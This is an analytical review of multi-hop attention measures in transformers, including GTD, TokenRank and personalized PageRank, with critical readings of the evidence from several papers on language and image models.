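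*Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2020) derives the same matrix for a network layer. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses personalized PageRank to choose which tokens' keys and values a language model should keep in memory. The two papers define α differently, so a setting copied from one will have a different effect in the other. Kim and Park's α is the probability of following another link, which is β here, while Wang and colleagues' α is the probability of jumping back. An α of 0.85 therefore means an average of 5.7 hops in Kim and Park's notation and less than 0.2 in Wang and colleagues' notation.

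Kim and Park also use multiple starting tokens instead of one. Their surfer can return to any token in a recent window, and tokens in the window's last quarter have double weight. Jeh and Widom prove that the result for a mixture of starting points is the same mixture of the individual results, which makes this easy to interpret.

### Single powers and the limit of all powers

Erel and colleagues define two related measures that do not sum over path lengths. Multi-bounce attention for token i is row i of Aᵐ, where m is the chosen number of bounces, so one bounce is ordinary direct attention. To measure which tokens lead to token j, they rescale the columns of A to sum to one and then use the transposed matrix. This usually gives different numbers from column j of Aᵐ.

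TokenRank is the limit after infinitely many bounces. It is a vector π that one more hop leaves unchanged, πA = π. For the limit to exist and be the same from every starting token, it is enough that every token can reach every other and that the process doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Attention matrices don't always satisfy these conditions, so Erel and colleagues borrow PageRank's solution and replace A with

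αA + (1 − α)U

where every entry of U is 1/n. At each step the marker then has a chance of 1 − α of jumping to a random token. They also define a version for outgoing attention, again by rescaling the columns and transposing.

The table compares the measures for token 3 in the example, with β = 0.9 where a discount applies.

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attention, A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
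| Two bounces, A² | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Three bounces, A³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| G with K = 3, rows rescaled to sum to one | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Personalized PageRank | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Limit of all powers, no random jumps | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two bounces are the easiest to interpret, because each entry measures paths of exactly two hops and there is no discount to choose. The sum G is safer when the relevant path could have two, three or four hops, but it doesn't show how many hops the path has. The limit of many bounces doesn't depend on the starting token, so it can't describe a relationship between two tokens. Under a causal mask it is also uninformative, because all the weight ends up on the first token.

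Random jumps fix this, but they also turn TokenRank into a discounted sum. Jeh and Widom point out that ordinary PageRank, with jumps to any page, is the average of every page's personalized PageRank. TokenRank with α = 0.9 is therefore the average of the rows of the personalized PageRank matrix with β = 0.9. In the example, it is (0.887, 0.077, 0.037). TokenRank ranks tokens in the same order as Katz's column sums with the same discount.

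The discount thus determines where a column-sum ranking falls between two extremes. Benzi and Klymko prove for a broad class of networks that the ranking is close to the one by direct links when the parameter is small, and to the one by the dominant eigenvector when the parameter is near its upper limit. *Economic Networks* (2022) states the upper limit for graphs in which every node can reach every other. For an attention head with that property, the two extremes are the plain column sums of A and TokenRank without random jumps.

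### Choosing the discount and the maximum length

Katz recommended setting 1/a between the largest eigenvalue and about twice that value. For an attention matrix, this means a β between 0.5 and 1, so 0.9 is a conventional choice. Jeh and Widom set c to about 0.15, which corresponds to β = 0.85, and cite experiments in which small changes to c made little difference. Kim and Park also use 0.85.

Wang and colleagues find that a maximum path length K between 3 and 10 works well in their networks, and that fewer hops are enough when most nodes are only a few steps apart. Attention allows any two unmasked tokens to connect in one hop, which suggests a small K. Kim and Park's rankings of tokens also settle within a few hops.

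But the evidence for robustness to these settings concerns rankings or a method's performance, and the GTD value itself changes with the settings. Here is the example again with β = 0.9 and different maximum lengths.

| K | GTD of the whole matrix | GTD of row 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| Unlimited | 0.990 | 0.988 |

Lowering β to 0.5 has a similarly large effect, reducing GTD from 0.87 to 0.45 when K = 4. GTD values are therefore comparable only if they use the same β and K, and a single value means little without the row 1 figure for the same settings.

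Rescaling the powers makes the score easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues choose weights that sum to one, so the rows of their combined matrix still sum to one. If we likewise divide G by its row total before computing GTD, row 1 scores exactly 0.5 for any β and K, and the example scores 0.515. A value above 0.5 then means that the indirect weights are more concentrated than the direct ones. For fixed settings, rescaling doesn't change the ranking of heads, so the main reason to use the raw version is to compare with published values.

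An alternative to the geometric discount is the matrix exponential, which Benzi and Klymko also analyze. It gives paths of t hops a weight of βᵗ/t! and converges for any β. As *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes, the factorial discounts long paths much faster. With β = 1, a three-hop path gets a third of the weight of a two-hop path, and a four-hop path gets a twelfth. An analyst who mainly cares about two or three hops could use this instead of a hard cutoff.

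### Keeping or removing self-attention

Katz set the diagonal of the choice matrix to zero by convention, since people don't vote for themselves. The case for doing the same with attention is strong if the aim is to count paths that pass through another token. In the example, zeroing the diagonal leaves only one path of two or more hops, from token 3 through token 2 to token 1. G then has a single nonzero entry, 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, and GTD drops from 0.76 to 0.22.

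Removing the diagonal also prevents double counting of weight that has collected on token 1. Every hop in a causally masked model then goes strictly backward, so no path has more than n − 1 hops and the sum ends there even without a discount. In a model without a mask, a path can still go from token i to token k and back, so removing the diagonal solves only part of the problem.

Removing self-attention also has drawbacks. It discards part of what the head learned, and rescaling the rows afterward can badly exaggerate weak links. If a token puts 0.99 of its weight on itself and 0.01 on one other token, rescaling turns that 0.01 into 1. For counting indirect paths, it seems best to remove the diagonal without rescaling the other weights.

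The choice has less effect on TokenRank, at least when every token gets the same amount of extra self-attention. Erel and colleagues show that averaging A with the identity matrix, a common way of representing residual connections, leaves the long-run distribution unchanged and only slows the approach to it. A discounted sum does change, because paths that take more steps lose more weight.

### One head or an average of heads

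An analyst can also average the heads of a layer before computing G. This gives a single matrix to study, but its powers include paths that switch between heads. Suppose a layer has two heads. Token 3 attends to token 2 in one, token 2 attends to token 1 in the other, and all other tokens in each head attend to themselves. The square of the averaged matrix connects token 3 to token 1 with a weight of 0.25, although neither head's own square connects them. No information travels along this path, because both hops happen in the same layer.

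Erel and colleagues describe averaging the heads as a mixture of Markov chains and consider it reasonable if the heads are fairly similar. As an alternative, they weight each head by the second-largest eigenvalue of its matrix. A large second eigenvalue means attention weight stays within groups of tokens for many steps, which they associate with meaningful structure. Random matrices have very small second eigenvalues.

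This weighting doesn't work well for models with a causal mask. The mask makes the attention matrix triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and the second-largest is just the largest self-attention weight of any token after the first. In the three-token example it is 0.2, from token 2. For these models, it is safer to compute G for each head and then average the results, if a summary is needed at all.

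### Other changes to the matrix

Kim and Park make two further changes. First, they multiply each token's PageRank score by the length of its value vector, because a token with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector adds little to the residual stream. This accounts for the size of the value vector of the last token on a path, but not for whether the intermediate tokens pass on the information in it.

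Second, one variant of their method replaces A with a matrix of shared attention. It starts from AᵀA, whose entry for two tokens is large when the same later tokens attend to both, and rescales the rows to sum to one. Each hop then links two tokens through a token that attends to both. Hops can go forward as well as backward, so weight no longer has to collect on the first token. With the three-token matrix, a marker on token 1 would move to token 2 with probability about 0.09. Because the hops link tokens that are attended to together, the paths don't represent one token attending to another.

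### From a whole matrix to pairs of tokens

GTD is a single number for a whole attention matrix, so it can't support a claim that one particular token depends on another. In a model without a mask, reordering the rows and columns of A in the same way leaves GTD unchanged. One strong indirect path and many weaker ones can also produce the same score. Indirect entropy has the same limitation.

To assess a claim about a pair of tokens, an analyst would use that pair's entry in G. In a two-key lookup prompt, this means comparing G(i, j) with the direct weight A(i, j), where i is the final position and j is the answer letter. The entry doesn't show which token lies in between, because it sums over all routes. For two hops, the analyst can list the product A(i, k) · A(k, j) for every token k and see which are large.

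## What within-head measures have found in trained models

Lee and colleagues tested GTD on small language models, and Erel and colleagues tested multi-bounce attention and TokenRank on models that classify or generate images. Repeated attention steps clearly help with some image tasks, but the evidence that GTD predicts a language model's performance is much weaker.

### A method for spreading attention

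Lee and colleagues suspected that small models perform worse when their attention concentrates on a few tokens. To address this, they proposed Self-Attention One-step Belief Propagation (SAOBP), which adjusts each attention matrix after the softmax. Belief propagation is an algorithm in which variables in a graph exchange messages about their likely values. In SAOBP, each token is a variable, its possible values are the tokens it can attend to, and its row of the attention matrix gives the starting probabilities.

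Every token receives one message from each of the others. In the main version, BP-High, the new weight from token j to token k is

A′(j, k) = (1/Zⱼ) · A(j, k) · Πᵢ [A(i, k) + e^λ · (1 − A(i, k))], for all i other than j

where λ sets the strength of the effect and Zⱼ makes the new row sum to one. The bracket equals e^λ if token i gives k no weight, and 1 if token i gives k all its weight. Token j therefore shifts its attention away from tokens that many others already attend to.

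For example, suppose token j splits its weight evenly between tokens a and b. Twenty other tokens each put half their weight on a and none on b, and the remaining tokens put equal weight on a and b. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smallest model, j's weight on a drops from 0.50 to 0.13 and its weight on b rises to 0.87.

This formula contains no two-hop paths, although Lee and colleagues describe SAOBP as adding multi-hop relationships to attention. A path from j through i to k would multiply A(j, i) by A(i, k), but here a message from token i has the same effect whether or not j attends to i. In the example, j gives the twenty tokens no weight. BP-High is closer to a penalty on popular tokens, so good results with it wouldn't show that indirect paths help.

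They also trained two variants for comparison. BP-Low replaces e^λ with e^−λ, so popular tokens gain weight instead of losing it. BP-ElemMul drops the penalty and makes the new weight between tokens i and j proportional to Σₖ A(i, k) · A(j, k), which is large when both attend to the same tokens.

### Results on language tasks

Because SAOBP changes the attention layer, Lee and colleagues had to train their models from scratch. They used three sizes of BERT-style model, with 11, 29 and 41 million parameters. The two smaller sizes have four layers and the largest has eight. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on GLUE (a set of short language tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a scenario), RACE-Middle (reading-comprehension questions from school exams) and SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage). The table gives scores without SAOBP and with BP-High.

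| Parameters | GLUE | HellaSwag | RACE-Middle | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 53.4 → 54.7 | 28.1 → 29.6 | 28.5 → 29.5 | 19.2 → 24.1 |
| 29 million | 56.6 → 58.0 | 30.3 → 30.8 | 29.4 → 31.3 | 30.1 → 29.7 |
| 41 million | 69.3 → 69.9 | 33.3 → 33.7 | 31.3 → 33.8 | 49.1 → 50.4 |

BP-High improves 11 of the 12 scores, but most of the gains are small. Every result comes from a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs of the same model. On RACE-Middle, where guessing gives 25%, each score is an average over 1,024 samples. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the smallest model gained.

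The GLUE scores for the 29-million-parameter model are averages over the individual tasks. The paper's summary table gives 54.0 and 57.6 instead, which makes the improvement look more than twice as large. The task averages also put BP-Low at about 57.5, above the unmodified model, although BP-Low is supposed to make attention worse.

Lee and colleagues compared BP-High with two earlier methods for preventing concentrated attention, one that penalizes heads with low entropy and one that controls the query and key weights. BP-High scored 29.65 on SQuAD, against 26.76 and 26.15 for the other two, and 71.63 on QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, against 70.30 and 71.07. But these BP-High scores match those of the 29-million-parameter model, whose unmodified version scored slightly higher on both tasks, with 30.08 and 71.68. On these tasks, then, the comparison shows only that BP-High lowered scores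 less than the other two methods did.

They also report that the benefit shrinks as models grow, and suggest that larger models already capture global structure through their depth. The HellaSwag scores fit this trend, but the gain on RACE-Middle grows from 1.1 to 2.4 points between the smallest and largest models. BP-High also increases the time to process a batch by 40% to 64%.

### Whether GTD tracks performance

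To check GTD, Lee and colleagues compared it with two established graph statistics. The clustering coefficient measures how often a token's neighbors are linked to each other. Betweenness centrality measures how often tokens lie on the shortest paths between others. Across heads and text samples from RACE-Middle, GTD had a correlation of 0.70 with clustering and −0.43 with betweenness. They conclude that a high GTD indicates an attention graph with many connections and little reliance on a few bridging tokens.

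This is modest support, because all three numbers come from the same attention matrices and none measures what the model does with the information. The relationship with clustering also reverses when SAOBP changes the model. In all three model sizes, BP-High raises average GTD and lowers clustering. In the smallest model, GTD rises from 0.75 to 0.78 while clustering drops from 0.25 to 0.16. Lee and colleagues attribute this to many weak long-range links, which clustering doesn't capture well.

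The main evidence is correlations between GTD and task scores across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The analysis used 10 to 20 checkpoints for the smallest model and at least 20 for the others. It was also repeated with a version of GTD that spans several layers.

| Correlation with | Single-head GTD | Cross-layer GTD |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | −0.97 | −0.87 |
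| SST-2 sentiment accuracy | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| RACE-Middle accuracy | 0.74 | 0.61 |

These correlations are high, but we would expect about the same even if GTD had no connection to performance. Perplexity usually falls and accuracy usually rises as a model trains, so any property of attention that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate with both. The number of training steps would probably correlate with them as well as GTD does. The p-values, all below 0.02, don't rule this out, because the standard test assumes that checkpoints are independent, and successive checkpoints are nearly the same model. A better test would correlate the *changes* in GTD and accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, or compare separately trained models after the same number of steps.

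If GTD measures the flow of information, it is also odd that the cross-layer version correlates less strongly than the single-head version with three of the four scores, since it should be closer to what the model computes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the single-head version still captures a meaningful aspect of the model's dynamics and is useful for studying layers separately. A shared training trend would explain both sets of correlations equally well.

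The one exception to the pattern is the 29-million-parameter model, in which GTD correlates negatively with HellaSwag accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network with only four layers can't integrate the richer indirect flow. But the 11-million-parameter model also has four layers, and its correlation is positive.

### Comparing finished models

Finished models are more informative because the training trend can't explain differences between variants of the same size. Lee and colleagues report these averages on RACE-Middle:

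| Parameters | Variant | GTD | Indirect entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Unmodified | 0.75 | 2.20 | 28.48 |
| | BP-High | 0.78 | 2.56 | 29.53 |
| | BP-Low | 0.78 | 1.40 | 23.33 |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.77 | 2.43 | 29.89 |
| 29 million | Unmodified | 0.79 | 2.18 | 29.39 |
| | BP-High | 0.80 | 2.51 | 31.34 |
| | BP-Low | 0.80 | 1.80 | 28.76 |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.78 | 2.41 | 31.48 |
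| 41 million | Unmodified | 0.75 | 2.17 | 31.34 |
| | BP-High | 0.79 | 2.52 | 33.77 |
| | BP-Low | 0.84 | 2.45 | 25.28 |
| | BP-ElemMul | 0.78 | 1.87 | 33.15 |

In the smallest model, BP-High and BP-Low have the same GTD but differ by more than six points in accuracy. In the largest, the variant with the highest GTD has the lowest accuracy, which is close to chance. Within each size, GTD and accuracy are negatively correlated, at about −0.3, −0.4 and −0.7, which is the opposite of what the checkpoints suggested. But four variants are too few for a reliable estimate, and the negative values come mainly from BP-Low.

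Lee and colleagues observed that heads with a GTD between about 0.6 and 0.8 tended to be associated with better performance, while heads below 0.5 or above 0.85 were often associated with worse performance or unstable training. They don't claim that a higher GTD is always better. All twelve averages in the table fall between 0.75 and 0.84, so they hardly test the observed pattern. The little evidence they provide is against it, because BP-Low is inside the good range in the two smaller models and has the lowest accuracy in both.

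Accuracy is also a property of the whole model, so testing a claim about individual heads would require removing heads one at a time. Another problem with the upper limit is that, with β = 0.9 and K = 4, any matrix that squaring leaves unchanged scores 0.856, whether its attention is completely collapsed or perfectly uniform.

Lee and colleagues also use indirect entropy to interpret their results. They argue that although BP-Low has a high GTD, its attention isn't really global because its indirect paths mostly lead to the same few tokens. This explanation fits the two smaller models, where indirect entropy correlates with accuracy at 0.99 and 0.93 across the four variants. In the largest model, though, BP-Low has the second-highest indirect entropy and the worst accuracy, while BP-ElemMul has the lowest indirect entropy and the second-best accuracy. They write that BP-Low greatly reduces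 "(or elevates)" entropy and regard either as a sign of skewed attention, which makes their explanation hard to test.

They also find that the best GTD depends on the task. On SQuAD, the most accurate variant has a lower GTD, while on SST-2 a higher GTD goes with better accuracy. An analyst therefore can't tell from GTD alone whether a head is working well. For now, GTD seems most useful for noticing that two heads or two training runs differ.

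### A suspicious drop in perplexity

Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models. BP-High reduced perplexity on WikiText from 297.1 to 68.4 in the smallest model, from 321.4 to 75.0 in the next, and from 67.5 to 6.8 in the largest. A perplexity of 67.5 means that the correct next token received an average probability (geometric mean) of about 1.5%, and 6.8 means almost 15%. This would be a remarkable improvement from an adjustment to the attention weights.

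One possible explanation is that information leaks from later tokens. In a causal model, row j of the attention matrix must not depend on anything after token j. But SAOBP multiplies messages from all other rows, including those of later tokens, which depend on what those tokens are. If messages from later rows reach row j, they can alter its weights even when token j attends only to earlier tokens. During training, a model could learn to use these changes to help predict the next token.

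Lee and colleagues say they blocked messages from "masked (i.e., future) tokens" to keep infinite or noisy values out of the calculation. This prevents leakage if it means that row j ignores every later row, but if the code only skips the masked entries within each row, later rows still influence row j.

The other results for these models are consistent with a leak. With BP-High, accuracy on RACE-Middle increased by about one point or less and was still between 21% and 23%, which is below chance. A leak makes every answer option look more likely, so it would greatly reduce perplexity without helping the model choose between them. The unmodified models may also have trained badly, since the second-smallest had higher perplexity than the smallest.

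An easy direct check is to change the last token of a text and compare the model's predictions at all earlier positions, which must stay the same apart from rounding. Alternatively, one can compute the perplexity by giving the model only the preceding text for each prediction. Until someone has run one of these checks on the trained models, the perplexity figures shouldn't count as evidence for SAOBP.

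### Two bounces for image segmentation

Erel and colleagues had a clearer target for comparison, because people had already marked the objects in their benchmark's 4,276 images, which cover 445 categories. They added noise to each image and gave it to FLUX-Schnell, an image generator whose attention layers process words and image patches together. They then used the attention between the category word, such as "cat", and the image patches to decide which patches belong to the object.

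Direct attention can link a word to image patches in two ways. The word's row shows which patches the word attends to, and its column shows which patches attend to the word. Adding a second bounce to the column version also gives weight to patches that attend to the word indirectly, through other patches. The table includes results with heads averaged equally and with heads weighted by their second-largest eigenvalue. mIoU measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, and mAP measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels.

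| Method on FLUX | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, one bounce | 73.96 | 54.65 | 82.64 |
| Column, one bounce | 80.55 | 64.02 | 87.20 |
| Row, two bounces | 83.73 | 69.58 | 93.68 |
| Column, two bounces, plain average of heads | 84.00 | 70.02 | 94.28 |
| Column, two bounces, eigenvalue weighting | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Column, three bounces | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |
| ConceptAttention, an earlier method | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

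The second bounce adds about 6 points of mIoU to the column version and about 15 to the row version. The paper's main comparison changes the number of bounces and the head weighting together, but weighting the heads instead of taking a plain average adds only 0.12 points of accuracy, 0.18 of mIoU and 0.01 of mAP.

The advantage over the best earlier method, ConceptAttention, is less clear. Two bounces score about 4 points higher on mAP and 1 point higher on accuracy, but almost 1 point lower on mIoU. Erel and colleagues also list older methods with much lower scores, such as attention rollout, with an mIoU of 55.42. Those methods ran on different networks, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra bounce contributed.

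Adding a third bounce lowers the column version's mIoU by nearly 7 points, which leaves it slightly worse than a single bounce. The row version loses less than 1 point. Erel and colleagues explain that the column version eventually settles on tokens that attend widely to others, which usually lie in the background. The paper compares these settings on the benchmark used for its main result, so the best one may do a little worse on new images.

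### TokenRank and column sums

TokenRank measures each token's importance to the whole image, so it should be compared with the column sum, the total direct attention a token receives. Erel and colleagues first compared how much information the two measures contain. They computed a map of token importance for every head and layer of three vision models, and trained a linear classifier to recognize the image's category from these maps alone. The images came from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

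| Model | Center patch's row | Column sum | TokenRank | CLS token's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 65.81 | 75.52 | 77.50 | 79.92 |
| DINOv2 | 79.01 | 91.34 | 93.27 | 95.11 |
| CLIP | 69.96 | 75.80 | 76.13 | 74.90 |

TokenRank performs much better than the center patch's row, but it beats the column sum by only about 2 points in the DINO models and 0.3 points in CLIP. Most of the improvement over a single row therefore comes from combining the attention of all tokens rather than from following indirect paths. In the DINO models, the CLS token, an extra token used to summarize the image, performs better than TokenRank.

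The second experiment comes closer to testing what the models use. Erel and colleagues ranked the tokens in each head by importance and blocked attention to the highest-ranked ones in the first half of the layers. They gradually blocked more tokens and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve as a share of the original accuracy, so a lower number means the ranking was better at finding important tokens.

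| Model family | Random order | Center patch's column | Column sum | TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DINOv1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TokenRank is best in all four families, but only DINOv2 shows a clear margin over the column sum. In CLIP and DINOv1, its margin is only 0.01 even over the center patch's column, which shows how much each token attends to that one patch. Neither this comparison nor the classifier comparison uses eigenvalue weighting, so the differences come from the rankings themselves. The experiment shows that the highest-ranked tokens matter to the classification, but not that their influence traveled along indirect paths, because blocking a token also removes all direct attention to it in those layers.

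Erel and colleagues also tried TokenRank in self-attention guidance, a technique that finds important regions of an image during generation, blurs them and steers the generator away from the blurred version. Replacing column sums with TokenRank reduced the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 52.48 to 50.14. The same generator without guidance scored 45.77, so by this measure guidance made the images worse even with TokenRank.

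Other researchers have used similar rankings. *Zero-TPrune* (2023) had already applied a weighted PageRank to each head's attention matrix to decide which image tokens a model could discard. *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) uses the same kind of score to rank tokens for image generation. Both rank tokens within each head and then combine the rankings, so neither counts paths that switch between heads.

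*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses TokenRank itself, combined with the size of the value vectors as in Kim and Park, to help build an extra token that carries global information about an image. The extra token lowered an image generator's FID from 21.2 to 20.1. The main comparison changes several parts of the method at once, so it doesn't show how much TokenRank contributed.

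### Why repeated steps suit image patches

Erel and colleagues attribute the gain from a second bounce to the clusters that similar patches form by attending to one another. If one patch of a cat attends only weakly to the word "cat" but attends to other cat patches that do attend to the word, the second bounce raises its score. A background patch that happens to attend to the word gains less, because the patches it attends to give the word less attention.

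In one head of DINOv1, the second-largest eigenvalue was 0.44 for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels. With random pixels, the attention weight spread out after a single step instead of forming clusters. This is only one example, but it fits the explanation.

Stronger support comes from *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026), which gets a similar benefit without using attention weights for the steps. It starts with ConceptAttention's score for each patch and category, links each patch to its 60 most similar patches based on the model's internal features, and spreads the scores along these links. At each of 30 steps, a patch keeps a tenth of its original score and takes the rest from its neighbors. On PASCAL VOC, another segmentation benchmark, this spreading alone raised mIoU from 0.527 to 0.564 and mAP from 0.711 to 0.755.

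The links in this method describe similarity, so they needn't correspond to any movement of information inside the model. Two bounces of attention may also work because the attention matrix mainly shows which patches belong together.

Text has less of this structure. Neighboring words often play different roles, and the useful path may run through a token that has little in common with the answer. In a two-key lookup prompt such as "red = lamp. lamp = Q", blending the scores of similar tokens could easily make the correct letter harder to tell from the wrong one. A causal mask also prevents two different tokens from both attending to each other within a head, so the clusters that retain attention weight can't form in the same way. BERT-style models have no such mask, so the difference between words and patches matters more in those models.

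### Repeated steps in large language models

Kim and Park ran the most direct test on text, checking whether personalized PageRank can predict which tokens a language model will attend to later. They took five 4,096-token passages from Paul Graham's essays and chose 25 positions in each. At each position, they scored the preceding tokens in two ways. The first score was the direct attention from that position in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over heads. The second, personalized PageRank, started from the same attention and spread it along the attention matrix.

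The PageRank scores agreed better with later attention. When Kim and Park removed low-scoring tokens from the model's memory, choosing them by PageRank also changed the model's predictions less than choosing them by direct attention. This result is meaningful because the test measures an effect on the output.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the indirect paths. The direct score uses one row of the attention matrix, while PageRank also uses the rows of the tokens that this row attends to. A token that receives attention from many positions will probably keep receiving it, and a simple column sum would show that. Kim and Park compared PageRank with random scores, recency, word frequency and the single row, but not with a column sum. In the image experiments, the column sum accounted for most of the advantage over a single row.

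They also tested their full method, which multiplies PageRank by the length of the value vector, on 16 long-text tasks with Qwen3-8B. The columns show how much of the stored text the method removed. With nothing removed, the model scored 47.27.

| Score used to choose tokens | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank alone | 44.30 | 41.24 | 37.42 | 32.86 |
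| Value length alone | 48.76 | 48.53 | 44.66 | 35.17 |
| Both | 48.56 | 48.92 | 46.26 | 37.59 |

PageRank alone does worse than value length alone at every level. It adds 2.4 points at 90%, when memory is very tight, but almost nothing at 50%. A variant that links tokens through shared attention does better with PageRank alone, scoring 45.02 at 50%, but still falls below value length.

In variable tracking, a model must follow a chain of assignments from one variable to the next. Kim and Park's method kept a perfect score on this task with Qwen3-30B-A3B after removing half the stored text, while SnapKV, which selects tokens by direct attention from recent positions, scored only 27.3. SnapKV's low score doesn't seem to come from missing indirect paths in particular, because it did just as badly on retrieval tasks (27.6 against 84.4), most of which need only a single lookup.

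The number of hops made little difference to the results. With half the text removed, the method scored 49.10 with two hops, 48.92 with three and 48.76 with ten. The comparison lacks a one-hop version, which is the most important control. One hop from the recent tokens would be little more than a weighted column sum of their direct attention, so its score would show whether the indirect paths add anything.

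## How concentrated attention hides or imitates indirect paths

Lee and colleagues treat a very low GTD as a sign of collapsed attention. They argue that when a token puts nearly all its attention on one or two others, its dependencies are mostly direct, so routes through other tokens weaken and GTD should fall.

This is inconsistent with how GTD is calculated. With GTD's settings, completely collapsed attention always scores at least 0.67, and some patterns without useful indirect paths score 0.86. Attention sinks add to the problem in language models, because weight concentrated on the first token looks like strong indirect attention.

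### Evidence that concentrated attention does harm

Lee and colleagues call this kind of collapse localization. Their main source for its harmful effects is *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, by Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues at Apple. That paper uses "entropy collapse" for the extremely low attention entropy that accompanies unstable training.

Zhai and colleagues tested the connection by suddenly multiplying all attention scores by ten while training an image classifier, which makes the softmax much sharper. Doing this in epoch 10 drove entropy in the first layer almost to zero and made training unstable. In epoch 50 the drop was smaller and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than one trained without the change. They also proved a lower bound on attention entropy that shrinks exponentially as the query and key weights grow, so a collapse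 can happen quickly.

Their remedy divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most the matrix can stretch a vector) and multiplies the result by a learned factor. Training diverged in seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup without the remedy, but converged in all eight with it, at an average accuracy of 81.4%. But the remedy changes every linear layer, so higher entropy may not be the only reason it works.

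Later work also links low entropy to failed training. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that if the initial query and key weights vary too much, tokens attend to a few random others, and residual connections don't prevent this. *TQL* (2026) studies transformers that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Attention entropy fell nearly to zero as these models were made larger, and larger models did slightly better in the two puzzle environments where entropy fell least. Developers of large models also limit attention scores during training. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used a clipping method, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026).

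This evidence concerns whether training succeeds, and none of these works measures indirect paths. Zhai and colleagues also distinguish entropy collapse from rank collapse, in which attention mixes tokens until they all have the same vector. Under entropy collapse, the attention matrix keeps a high rank, so different tokens can still receive different information.

### Concentration that builds a path

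Another of Lee and colleagues' sources, *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024), comes close to the opposite conclusion. Bao and colleagues define attention as localized when only a few tokens are likely to contribute to the gradient that trains the query and key weights. In their theory, attention localizes and its entropy stays high when the eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix cluster around a nonzero value. When they pushed a one-layer language model toward this condition during training, its attention entropy rose and its perplexity improved. They acknowledge that they can't yet explain why localization would help, and their theory treats text as a random walk. Even so, their results don't support using "localization" to mean low entropy or poor performance.

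Concentrated attention can create a multi-step circuit. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence the second time it appeared. At the checkpoint where a model first succeeded, some heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to sharp patterns. One head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, as in an induction circuit.

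Baherwani and colleagues then took the checkpoint just before the model succeeded and replaced the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads with the sharper ones from the later checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, the model needed both the previous-token head and the copying head. Attention became more concentrated in these heads *because* the model was learning an indirect path.

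Lee and colleagues' models don't fit their argument well either. In sample attention maps from the deeper layers of the unmodified models, they report a mean sparsity of 0.89 to 0.92, which suggests that about nine in ten weights are close to zero. Yet on another task the same models had average GTDs between 0.75 and 0.79, within the range that Lee and colleagues associate with good performance.

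### How GTD scores extreme attention patterns

A few simple matrices show what drives the score with β = 0.9 and K = 4. If squaring leaves A unchanged, all its powers equal A, and the discounts of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 make G 2.439 times A. This gives the score of 0.856 for every such matrix:

GTD = 2.439² / (1 + 2.439²) = 0.856

The first three patterns in the table below are of this kind.

In a cyclic shift, each token attends only to the one before it, and the first token attends to the last. Two, three and four hops then lead to three different tokens, so each hop count contributes its own squared discount. These add up to 0.9² + 0.81² + 0.729² = 1.998, so GTD is 1.998/2.998, or 0.67.

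The last row of the table describes a mixed pattern. Each token in one half of the text puts all its weight on a different token in the other half, and the tokens in that other half attend evenly to the whole text. All the rows assume 128 tokens and no causal mask.

| Pattern | Attention entropy (nats) | GTD |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens attend to the same token | 0 | 0.86 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | 0.86 |
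| Every token attends evenly to all tokens | 4.85 | 0.86 |
| Cyclic shift | 0 | 0.67 |
| Half attend to one token each, half attend evenly | 2.43 | 0.09 |

The score depends on where the attended tokens attend next. If token i puts all its weight on token k, row i of A² equals row k of A, so the indirect weight from token i is exactly as concentrated as row k. Erel and colleagues give a five-token example in which most direct attention goes to one token. That token passes its attention to a second, which passes it to a third, and the third ranks highest in the long run.

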